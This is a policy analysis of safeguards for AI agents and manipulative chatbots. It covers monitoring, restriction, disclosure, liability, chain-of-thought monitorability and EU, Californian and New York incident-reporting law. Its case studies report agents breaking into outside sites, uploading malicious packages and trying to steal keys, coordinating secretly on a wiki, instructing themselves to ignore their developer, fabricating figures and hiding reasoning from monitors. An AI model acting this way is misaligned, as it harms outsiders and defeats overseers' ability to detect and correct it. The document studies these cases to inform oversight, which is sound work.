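The policy card was accurate because the same researchers wrote both the card and the chatbot's instructions. A bookseller has an interest in writing something vaguer, such as "This assistant may highlight selected titles." Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that deployers could mislead people about a system's purpose, and conclude that disclosures should be binding and open to audit. But an auditor needs access to the assistant's instructions and records to check a disclosure. Enforcing a ban on sales goals would require much the same access, so disclosure loses some of its advantage as the less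 burdensome option.

Even an honest bookseller might not know what to disclose. If the assistant learned during training to steer customers, the bookseller could publish all of the assistant's instructions and still leave out the main reason for its behaviour.

Warnings may also become less effective over time. Each of these experiments covered a single session, while a regular customer might see the same label every week for years. Computer users learn to ignore security warnings they see often, and Smith and colleagues expect that repeated warnings about manipulation could lose their effect in the same way. Frequent false alarms would probably speed this up. Smith and colleagues also describe the risk of a "protective honeypot", in which an interface that exposes manipulation makes people feel safe enough to stay in a conversation they should leave. Their participants had to send at least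 seven messages, so the experiment couldn't measure whether people would have left.

Disclosure also leaves users to resist manipulation themselves, and some are less able to do so. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that participants who trusted AI more followed more of the steered recommendations and reported less awareness of manipulation. The people who most need a warning may therefore be the least likely to think they need one, although the correlations were weak to moderate and the researchers measured trust only after the conversations. Smith and colleagues argue that a system should respond when a user objects, for instance by dropping its hidden aim, so that people don't have to defend themselves repeatedly.

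Disclosure does not reach the people at risk when an agent harms outsiders, as in the Hugging Face break-in. An agent could identify itself to the websites it visits so that their owners could turn it away, but this would not stop an agent that breaks into a site after being refused. Manipulation can also harm outsiders. When the bookshop's assistant plays down an unsponsored novel, the novel's author loses a sale and never sees the conversation.

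### The case for transparency

Supporters of transparency can reply that these experiments measure the wrong thing, because disclosure is meant to give people the relevant facts and leave the decision to them, not to make them less persuadable. On this view, if 55.5% of informed customers choose a sponsored book and are happy with it, they have made their own choice, and a regulator that wants a lower figure is substituting its preferences for theirs.

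A serious reason to prefer disclosure is that it respects people's choices. A design limit applies to everyone, including people who want what it forbids. Some smokers want a coach that pushes them hard to quit, and some people enjoy role-play with an AI that stays in character. Gausen and colleagues favour disclosure on request because it lets people check what they are dealing with without spoiling such uses.

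This reply works only if the disclosure contains what people would want to know. The bookshop labels appear to have fallen short, since some customers gave up their books after the later explanation. Customers could learn from the labels that a publisher had paid, but not that the chatbot was disparaging the alternatives, and they couldn't consent to a practice that nobody had described. The reply is more convincing when the disclosure states the intent in full, and when the person who reads it bears the consequences and can reverse a bad decision. Buying a novel meets those last two conditions, but moving a pension into a risky investment may not.

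Transparency might also change how companies set up their assistants before customers use them. Participants who read the policy chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, whereas the AI label had no such effect. A bookseller that had to publish an instruction telling its assistant to steer customers might delete it instead. Disclosure would then lead the company to limit its own assistant, which would protect even customers who never read the instructions. However, none of these experiments tested how companies respond, and a bookseller could instead move the sales goal from the published instructions into the model's training.

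## When to monitor, when to restrict and when to do both

Monitoring misses some harm, restriction blocks some useful work, and disclosure does too little to replace either. A company choosing safeguards for a particular task can estimate how much harm each option would miss and how much useful work it would block.

### A cost comparison for one task

Suppose an agent answers suppliers' emails. With each email, there is a small chance q that it attempts something harmful, through its own error or because an outsider has hijacked it. A successful attempt does H dollars of harm.

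A monitor stops a share d of harmful attempts in time and raises false alarms on a share f of harmless tasks. Each false alarm costs c, and running the monitor costs m per task. The expected cost per task is:

monitoring = q(1 − d)H + (1 − q)fc + m

A restriction leaves a share r of harmful attempts possible. It also removes useful work worth V per task and costs e to run:

restriction = qrH + V + e

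If the company uses both, an attempt does harm only when it gets past the restriction and the monitor. Nearly all tasks are harmless, so the cost is about:

both = qr(1 − d)H + V + e + fc + m

In this example with invented figures, the agent attempts harm in one task in 10,000. The monitor stops 90% of attempts, has a false-alarm rate of 1%, and costs 2 cents per task plus $5 per false alarm. The restriction blocks 95% of attempts, so r is 0.05, but it removes 50 cents' worth of useful work per task and costs 2 cents to run.

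| Harm from one successful attempt | No safeguard | Monitoring | Restriction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $0.10 | $0.08 | $0.53 | $0.59 |
| $10,000 | $1.00 | $0.17 | $0.57 | $0.60 |
| $100,000 | $10.00 | $1.07 | $1.02 | $0.64 |
| $1 million | $100.00 | $10.07 | $5.52 | $1.09 |

Having no safeguard costs least when the harm is below about $780. Monitoring alone is cheapest from there up to about $55,000, and combining monitoring with restriction is cheapest above that. Restriction alone is never the cheapest option with these figures.

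The $55,000 threshold comes from asking when a company that already has a monitor should add the restriction:

q(1 − d)(1 − r)H > V + e

The left side is the harm that the monitor would miss and the restriction would prevent. False alarms appear on neither side because the company pays for them with or without the restriction. The threshold would rise to about $547,000 if the monitor stopped 99% of attempts and fall to about $11,000 if it stopped only half. The case for restricting models therefore gets stronger as they become harder to monitor, even if they behave no worse.

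The value of the lost work matters just as much. Some restrictions remove nothing useful, as when a company takes email access away from an agent that never needs to send email. If V is zero and the other figures are unchanged, restriction is better than monitoring at every level of harm, and adding a monitor is worthwhile only when the harm exceeds about $15,600.

### What the result depends on

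The formula for using both assumes that the two safeguards fail independently, so that the monitor is as good at catching attempts that get past the restriction as it is at catching other attempts. This is doubtful, because an agent that can find an unknown gap in a sandbox may also be good at hiding what it does next. In the worst case, the monitor misses every attempt that gets past the restriction. For a harm of $1 million, using both would then cost $5.59 per task instead of $1.09, and restriction alone would be cheapest for any harm above $90,000.

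One mistake can also defeat both safeguards. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, the connection was left open because of a false belief that the environment was sealed, and the same belief would have misled one of the company's monitors. But a restriction can make monitoring easier. If an agent may contact only one outside website, any attempt to reach another is an obvious warning sign.

The comparison also requires knowing q, which nobody knows precisely for a new model. The threshold for adding the restriction is about $5,500 if the agent attempts harm in one task in 1,000, but about $5.5 million if it does so in one task in a million. Confirming a very low q, like confirming a very low false-alarm rate, takes tens of thousands of test runs, and the tests may mislead. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, warns that a model that seemed cooperative in testing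 could collect credentials or resist shutdown once in use. The safeguards can also change q, because criminals will look for services with weak ones.

When the deployer wants the harm, q is close to 1. In the bookshop experiment, the design limit removed 83% of the steering, so r is 0.17. Suppose a monitor could stop half the steering and the other invented figures stayed the same. Restriction would then be cheaper than monitoring once the steering caused more than about $1.50 of harm per conversation.

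Finally, the comparison assumes that money can measure the harm. This works for stolen funds or a damaged server, but a leaked medical record or a manipulated political opinion has no market price. Any value of H would be arbitrary for an agent that permanently escapes human control, which Cohen and colleagues want to prevent with a ban. Averages can also mislead. The formula treats a certain loss of $100 and a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $1 million as equal, although only the second could bankrupt a small company.

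For very serious harms, a government could instead set a maximum acceptable probability. Suppose it will tolerate one successful attempt in a billion tasks. If q is 1 in 10,000, a monitor working alone would have to stop 99.999% of attempts. Adding the restriction would lower that to 99.98%, if the two failed independently. No monitor described so far comes close to either figure, so a limit this strict would require a much tighter restriction.

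### Who bears the errors

The formulas add up everyone's losses, but different people bear them. When a monitor misses an attack, the victim usually bears the loss. False alarms disrupt users doing legitimate work, and some users get far more of them than others. An employee who writes fake password-stealing emails for staff training might set off the monitor every day, while most colleagues never do. A restriction is a loss to everyone who would have used the blocked function, including people who never learn that the product could have offered it.

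A company tends to count only the costs it pays itself. If it bears a tenth of the harm, it will add the restriction in the example only when the harm exceeds about $547,000, although the restriction is worthwhile for society above $55,000. A company can also restrict too readily. If it pays for all the harm but loses only 10 cents of the 50 cents that the restriction costs its users, it would add the restriction above about $12,600. Competition limits this error, because frustrated users can switch to another product.

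The bookseller has another reason to choose badly, because it counts lost profit from sponsored books as part of V, even when that profit comes from steering customers towards books they wouldn't otherwise want.

### Liability after harm and regulation before it

Courts can correct some of this by making companies pay for the harm they cause. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, analysed when this works better than requiring a certain level of care in advance. Under liability, a company chooses how much to spend on care by minimising:

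cost of care + chance of an accident × chance of being sued × the smaller of the harm and the company's assets

A company with $1 million in assets might cause $10 million of harm and have a 50% chance of being sued. It would expect to pay $500,000, or 5% of the harm, so it would take too little care.

Regulation avoids this problem because it applies whether or not anyone sues. But in Shavell's model the regulator doesn't know how much harm each company could do, so it has to set the same requirement for all of them. Its best option is the level of care that suits the average risk. Companies with below-average risk then have to spend too much on care, and the riskiest are allowed to spend too little.

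Another invented example shows how the two work together. Each of two companies has a 1 in (1 + x) chance of an accident if it spends x thousand dollars on care. An accident would do $100,000 of harm at the safer company and $400,000 at the riskier one. Both can pay for the harm in full, but victims sue only 64% of the time.

| Policy | Safer company spends | Riskier company spends | Total cost of care and expected harm |
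|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | $9,000 | $19,000 | $58,000 |
| Regulation alone | $14,800 | $14,800 | $61,200 |
| Liability alone | $7,000 | $15,000 | $59,500 |
| Both | $9,000 | $15,000 | $59,000 |

With both regulation and liability, the regulator can lower the requirement to $9,000, which is right for the safer company, because the threat of a lawsuit makes the riskier one spend more than that. This is Shavell's main result, but using both isn't always better. If victims sued only 25% of the time, liability would be too weak to make either company exceed the $14,800 requirement, so it would add nothing to regulation. If victims always sued and companies could always pay, liability alone would be best.

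An extension of the model covers a regulator that knows something about the risk that companies don't. The regulator can then require a level of care that corrects for companies underestimating the danger. This could apply to a government institute that has tested many developers' models and seen failures that a single deployer hasn't.

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) lists four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the company can pay, whether anyone will sue, and what each system costs to administer. A legally required restriction is regulation in Shavell's sense. Monitoring differs from liability because it can stop harm before it happens, but victims and courts can also use its records to establish who caused the harm, which helps liability work.

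These considerations favour regulation over liability for break-ins by agents. Organisations that Anthropic's models broke into hadn't noticed the intrusions, and a small developer might not be able to pay for the damage from a serious attack. Liability is also a poor fit for steering in the bookshop, because few customers would sue over the price of a novel. It works better for a wrong payroll payment, because the employee notices the error and knows whom to blame, and the employer probably understands its own payroll agent better than a regulator does.

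### Rules and standards

A legislator also has to decide how precisely to define what companies must do. "No payment above €500 without approval" is a rule, because its content is fixed before anyone acts. "Take reasonable care not to manipulate customers" is a standard, because a court decides what it requires after the event. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that rules typically cost more to create, while standards tend to cost more to interpret and apply. A rule therefore saves money when:

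number of cases × saving per case > extra cost of creating the rule

If a rule costs $2 million more to create and saves $50 per case, it pays for itself after 40,000 cases. This favours rules for frequent, similar actions, such as payments by agents.

Frequency alone doesn't justify a rule that can't pick out the right cases. A ban on mentioning low stock would block truthful warnings and leave the bookshop's assistant free to disparage unsponsored novels. Lawyers call such a rule both overinclusive and underinclusive. A standard against manipulation avoids both problems in principle, but someone has to apply it. A classifier that looks for manipulation in effect applies such a standard to every conversation, and trained raters often disagree about what the standard requires.

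Kaplow separates how detailed a law is from when its content is decided. A rule can include exceptions, such as allowing stock warnings when the shop's records support them. Exceptions make the rule fit better, but they also make it more work to write and check.

*Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023), an early survey of responses to AI persuasion, ran into the same difficulties. It considered prohibiting persuasive AI, identifying AI agents, making AI systems truthful, and using liability and regulation, and concluded that none would be fully effective. A complete ban would have to cover a large share of all AI, since almost anything might persuade someone. Identifying AI agents would help only partly, because people can be persuaded by a system they know isn't human, as later experiments confirmed.

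*Truthful AI* describes how people or other models could check a system beforehand, by certifying how its developer trained it, or afterwards, by judging its statements. It also points out a gap in existing consumer law. The US Federal Trade Commission doesn't evaluate boasts such as "this is the best product ever", presumably because customers discount them in advertisements. Customers might take the same boast much more seriously from an assistant they trust.

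Burtell and Woodside considered the spread of models a major obstacle to any regulation. At the time, anyone could rent the hardware to run an openly published model the size of GPT-3 for less than $20 an hour, and a thief who stole a private model could copy it across the internet. A developer can't monitor or restrict copies that other people run themselves, so its safeguards do little to stop a determined manipulator.

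### How each strategy supports the other

Monitoring can show which restrictions are worth their drawbacks. AISI, for example, tightened its agents' internet access after a security alert revealed that they were acting against real people. Learning this way requires at least one failure, so the restriction should come first where a single failure would be too serious. Staff can then relax it as evidence accumulates.

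Restrictions also protect monitoring. A log that the agent can't edit prevents forgeries like those in the Hugging Face case, and an overnight hold on large payments gives a reviewer time to act on a flag.

Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that detection hasn't kept pace with AI's capabilities and that "we can't contain or control what we can't see". The second claim is too strong, because a machine with no network connection can't reach a website whether or not anyone is watching. But people still need to check that the machine is really disconnected.

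### Restrictions that keep reasoning readable

Restricting hidden reasoning would mainly serve to make monitoring possible. Models write out long reasoning because they can do only so much in a single step. Developers could instead let them do more of it in "neuralese", which is hidden reasoning carried out in internal numbers that people can't interpret.

The issue became urgent in September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model do more reasoning before it writes anything (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but he didn't deny that the model used recurrence. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he has also warned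 against a race toward AI that can't be monitored.

Such a race is a coordination problem, according to Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Everyone might benefit if developers kept reasoning readable, but a developer that does so alone risks losing to competitors with cheaper models. They describe three ways to coordinate:

- Developers could make voluntary commitments together. This is most realistic if readable reasoning costs little.
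- A government could require it within its own country. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, a commentary by one of the report's authors, adds that governments could also refuse to buy models that fall below a certain level of monitorability.
- Countries could sign an agreement, which would reduce the risk that development simply moves abroad. The commentary considers this difficult but possible if the US and China both see it as in their interest.

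The right choice depends on the "monitorability tax", the cost to developers of keeping models monitorable compared with the benefit to society. The earlier example gives a rough value for that benefit. If a successful attempt does $10,000 of harm, and hiding the model's reasoning would cut the detection rate from 90% to 50%, then keeping the reasoning readable is worth 40 cents per task.

Nobody knows how large the tax will be. In the report's informal survey of technical AI safety researchers, the median guess was that neuralese would be ten times as efficient as readable reasoning by the time AI reaches human-level general ability, but the answers varied enormously. The commentary suggests that coordination may fail if the tax is more than about threefold. Suppose a task costs 10 cents with hidden reasoning. If readable reasoning cost three times as much, it would add 20 cents, which is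 less than the 40-cent benefit. If it cost ten times as much, it would add 90 cents and be worth the money only for harms above $22,500.

Part of what developers give up to keep models monitorable can already be measured. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and that the smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power. This finding applies to models that still write out their reasoning, so it is little help in estimating what developers would lose by giving up neuralese.

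In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) take the firmer position that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI. Some researchers similarly want a norm against taking even a first step towards hidden reasoning. A firm norm is easier to police than a trade-off that each company calculates for itself, but it would forbid small changes that do little harm to monitoring.

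### Measuring whether a model is still monitorable

A limit on hidden reasoning needs a measure that outsiders can check. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) recommends "opaque serial depth", roughly the length of the longest chain of computation a model can perform without passing through readable text. Companies would report it for all general-purpose models, including internal prototypes, that are at least as capable as the best public models from six months earlier. Outside evaluators could verify the reports without seeing the models' designs, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false claims.

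Limiting depth alone isn't enough. Going by Pachocki's figure, a cap at twice GPT-4's depth would have allowed Astra, which can solve much longer problems without written reasoning than the models before it. Redwood Research also acknowledges that agents could share internal data with one another in ways that barely increase depth.

The proposal therefore includes stress tests. Testers give a model an ordinary task and a harmful side task, then see whether it can complete the side task without a monitor catching it. They first simply tell the model to avoid detection, then try improved prompts, and then train it to hide what it's doing. A company would publish in advance the results it requires to adopt a riskier design. Redwood Research accepts that this would reveal some intellectual property, but considers the public interest strong enough to justify it.

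Less demanding proposals rely on disclosure. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers run standard monitorability tests and report the results with their models where appropriate. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators, two for the quality of the reasoning and two for how well monitoring works, and asks developers to give outsiders access to chains of thought. Its audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none disclosed all four indicators.

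Scores like these can be wrong in either direction. Existing scores can't detect reasoning encoded in innocent-looking text, as the author notes in a discussion of *A concrete roadmap towards safety cases*. But a model with a low score may still be safe to monitor if it can't plan a catastrophe without writing readable steps. The stress tests are therefore more useful to a regulator than a general score, because they measure whether the model can cause harm undetected.

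A limit on architecture also does not address other causes of the decline. Models get better at unwritten reasoning through ordinary training. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* notes that parts of the chain of thought from OpenAI's o3 model were already hard to decipher, even though they were text. One idea is to paraphrase a model's reasoning back to it during training, so that it can't learn to rely on phrases only it understands.

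The most serious objection in the commentary is that a temporary limit on hidden-reasoning designs could lead to a sudden jump in capabilities. If developers held back for a few years and the agreement then collapsed, they might apply all their accumulated computing power to the newly permitted designs at once. The extra years would still give researchers time to study models whose reasoning they can read and to develop ways of interpreting internal activations. The commentary leans towards preserving readable reasoning without reaching a firm conclusion. The risk of a jump is smaller if outside evaluators track hidden-reasoning designs from the start, because governments would then have some warning of what developers could switch to.

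## Laws that rely on monitoring

A developer whose monitor catches an agent breaking into somebody's server might prefer to fix the problem quietly. Some laws therefore require developers to keep records, report what goes wrong and answer a regulator's questions. The EU AI Act is the most detailed example. It regulates AI systems according to their use, and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the models, and national authorities supervise most of the systems.

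| Instrument in the AI Act | Who must act | Who gets the information | What can happen next | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | Developer builds it in, deployer keeps the logs | National authority, on request | Investigators reconstruct events | December 2027 |
| Human oversight | Deployer | The person in charge | That person overrides or stops the system | December 2027 |
| Monitoring after release | Developer, with data from deployers | Developer | Developer corrects the system | December 2027 in practice |
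| Incident report on a high-risk system | Developer | National authority | Authority must act within seven days | December 2027 in practice |
| Incident report on a model with systemic risk | Developer | AI Office | Questions, an evaluation or a fine | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Information request | Developer, when asked | AI Office | An evaluation or a fine | August 2026 |
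| Evaluator access | Developer, when asked | AI Office or experts it appoints | Required fixes or a fine | August 2026 |
| User disclosure | Developer or deployer | User | User decides what to do | August 2026 |

### High-risk systems

The Act requires logging, human oversight and monitoring after release for high-risk systems, which it defines mainly by their use. Screening job applicants is one such use. If an employer gives this work to an agent, the developer must have built the agent to record events automatically, and the employer must keep any logs it controls for at least six months. The employer must also assign a competent person to oversee the agent, with the power to override or stop it. That person must be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Awareness may not be enough, since Anthropic's paid testers let most dangerous commands through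 even though their job was to check them.

If the agent turns out to reject nearly everyone over 50, the employer has to stop using it and tell the developer. The developer must then notify the national market surveillance authority, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains. The developer normally has 15 days to do this, but only 10 if someone has died and 2 if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

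EU lawmakers postponed the start of these rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Some deployers must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before using a high-risk system, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) gives the same December date for that duty. The articles on incident reports and monitoring after release are in a different chapter of the Act, but they have little to apply to until the definition of a high-risk system takes effect.

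Even then, the bookshop's assistant and the research agent will usually fall outside the high-risk rules, because neither selling novels nor gathering figures is a listed use.

### Models with systemic risk

The Act sets separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold that Llama 3.1 exceeded more than threefold. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents. Article 55 requires developers to report "without undue delay", as quoted by the law firm network act legal in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission has published a template for these reports and says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

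The definition of a serious incident causes more trouble. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, notes that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague. The definition also refers to the malfunctioning of an AI "system", although Article 55 is about models.

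A voluntary code of practice that supplements the Act gives signatories, including OpenAI, five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. A company that breaks the Act's rules on models can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

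### What happened with RubyGems

RubyGems is a public library of downloadable code packages for the Ruby programming language. On 11 and 12 May 2026, AI agents submitted more than 2,000 packages to it. The site stopped accepting new users for four days and removed over 500 malicious packages. Security companies named the attack the "GemStuffer campaign" but couldn't work out its purpose, because the packages were retrieving documents that UK local governments had already made public.

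Four months later, on 11 September, outside researchers Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) concluded in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* that OpenAI's internal agents had uploaded the packages and had also tried to steal users' access keys. The researchers could examine only the public packages, not the agents' chains of thought, so they couldn't tell why the agents had chosen this route or whether the attempted theft had succeeded.

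OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used the site. It said they had done so only to reach the internet for "harmless tasks" and to collect public information, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). It also said it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

On 18 September a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. Euractiv's article, *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, presented this as a failure to follow the Act's rules. Whether OpenAI broke the law depends on how serious the incident was, when the company knew about it and whether the reporting duty covers agents still in training.

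A four-day freeze on new accounts does not clearly count as "serious harm to property". The code's category of cybersecurity breaches fits better if the agents tried to steal keys, which OpenAI hasn't confirmed. Euractiv notes that OpenAI did report the Hugging Face break-in, apparently its worst incident, and infers that the company may be interpreting the reporting duty narrowly.

The deadlines can't be applied without knowing when they began to run. If OpenAI had known on 12 May, the five-day limit would have run out on 17 May and the 15-day limit on 27 May. The researchers published 122 days after the attack. If the count starts on 12 September, when The Brussels Times reported OpenAI's confirmation, at least five days but fewer than 15 had passed when the spokesperson spoke to Euractiv. The duty to report already existed in May, but the Commission could not fine anyone for ignoring it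 until August.

Willison (2026), in a post also titled *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, sees two explanations for why OpenAI didn't tell RubyGems earlier. Either the company still couldn't find the attack in its own logs after the Hugging Face break-in, or it had found the attack and decided not to get in touch. A stricter reporting law would help if OpenAI knew about the attack, but if it didn't, it had nothing to report and only better monitoring would have helped.

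OpenAI's agents had also taken over a disused German-language wiki in the spring and written about 18,000 posts there, many of them messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered that too. Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported it to the European Commission. The Next Web, citing Reuters, says a Commission spokesperson confirmed a report but wouldn't say when it arrived, while Euractiv says OpenAI didn't report the incident. The Next Web's earlier article *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the case doesn't fit cleanly into either of the code's categories, because the agents stole nothing and did no measurable damage.

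This is a serious gap if regulators want early warnings. Agents that secretly coordinate on an abandoned website may do something worse on another site, but under the Act's definition, the duty to report is clear only after harm has happened.

### Models that never reach the market

EU product laws, including the AI Act, usually apply when a company puts a product on the market. OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model that it never released. If Article 55 covers only released models, a developer could run its most capable agents internally for months without having to report to anyone.

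The Commission rejects this reading. It told Tech Policy Press, for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), that the duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. This answer is convincing for a model the developer later sells but weaker for one that never leaves the company, and the Act also exempts some research. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, said in the same article that experts haven't agreed on what the AI Office may do about a model its developer is still testing.

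Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in but that future incidents may fall outside the reporting duty. Any company that expects incidents in internal testing to be exempt has a reason to keep its riskiest tests internal, and agents have already attacked outsiders several times during such tests.

### Asking instead of waiting

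The AI Office can request information even if a developer hasn't judged anything to be serious. It sent its first formal requests to more than 30 developers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining the power to enforce the rules on models. According to Soares, the requests asked how developers protect their models, whether they let outsiders test them and how they monitor them after release. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55.

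In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, the AI Office had asked both companies for information because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed since. Uuk adds that the Commission has asked about reports that new models are getting harder to monitor. No report on a single incident would have answered that question.

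According to Bloomberg's sources, by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, also quotes the Commission's official position that it has only sent requests and is assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission takes that view, the case would test whether the Act applies to unreleased models.

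Regulators still have to check what developers tell them. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter*, Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The groups ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The AI Office can demand access to a model and evaluate it, but Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, about one for each developer that received a request. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise.

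The Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models. These may matter more than the template for incident reports, because employees can reveal information that their company would prefer to withhold.

### Telling users and websites

Article 50 has applied since August 2026. Its first paragraph requires developers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people are told they are dealing with AI. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. Developers can omit it if a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that they are dealing with AI. Other paragraphs require machine-readable marks on generated content, labels on deepfakes, and a notice to people whose emotions a system is analysing. Image and text generators already on the market had until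 2 December 2026 to add the marks.

Article 50 therefore requires disclosure of the bookshop assistant's identity, but not of its sponsorship, persuasive intent or tactics. In the experiments described earlier, such a label barely changed how far people's views moved.

The article also protects only "natural persons", so it gives a website no right to know that an agent is visiting. An agent identifier would fill this gap, but the Act doesn't require one. An identifier is a name or digital signature that an agent attaches to its requests so that a site's owner can see which company is behind it and whom to contact. RubyGems accidentally got a crude version, because hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names and 15 listed "oai" as their author. Anyone can type "oai", but a verified identifier could have let RubyGems contact OpenAI on the first day. However, an agent trying to get past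 a block has a reason to leave its signature off. Identifiers therefore work well only if sites turn away unsigned agents, and a site can't always tell an unsigned agent from a person.

### California, New York and the United Kingdom

As of July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports on general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since passed their own laws.

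| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Large developers of such models |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
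| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

SB 53 requires developers to report deaths or injuries caused by losing control of a model or by its theft, and any harm that results from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. New York's act, as amended, closely follows these definitions.

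RubyGems almost certainly falls below that threshold. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) after the wiki incident that the transparency laws passed in the US so far "wouldn't actually cover these events". He wants legislators to extend them.

However, SB 53 addresses internal use more clearly than the EU's law does. Large developers must send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, normally every three months. They must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Outsiders can check a developer's conduct against its framework, but the developer writes the framework and gets the first say on what it means. In February, Fortune (2026) reported the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the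 group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

The size of the penalty affects whether a company reports at all. Suppose that disclosing an incident would cost a developer C in lost business, and that outsiders have a chance p of discovering it anyway. If they do, the developer loses C and pays a fine F. A developer that cares only about money will report when:

p × (C + F) > C

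If C is $20 million and p is 10%, the fine has to exceed $180 million. A fine of $1 million would have almost no effect. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be enough for a company with a turnover above $6 billion, provided that the Commission is willing to impose it. Raising p would reduce the fine needed. If outsiders discovered half of all hidden incidents, a fine of just over $20 million would be enough.

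The UK has no law requiring AI developers to report such incidents, and AISI tests models by agreement with the companies. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for an AI bill. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026).

Regulators can use their existing powers. The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, made enquiries in October 2026. The Commissioner can order an organisation to hand over information, and organisations must normally report a risky leak of personal data within 72 hours. These powers help only where personal data is involved. They would probably cover stolen user accounts, but not thousands of posts that agents wrote to each other on an empty wiki.

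### Voluntary reports and public databases

Developers say they are already disclosing more than the law demands. On 16 September, five days after the RubyGems revelations, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* together with accounts of six incidents. In one, a model wrote instructions into its own summaries to ignore messages from its developer. In another, a model looked for leaked access keys online and then made up earnings figures when it couldn't get the real ones. Few of these cases would clearly count as serious incidents under the AI Act, so the framework covers cases that the law misses.

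Any OpenAI employee can flag a case. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company plans to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which generally involve third parties, take longer. RubyGems would probably have been among the slowest to be published, even though outsiders need a warning most urgently. The company may issue an early notice, but it can delay the details for security or legal reasons.

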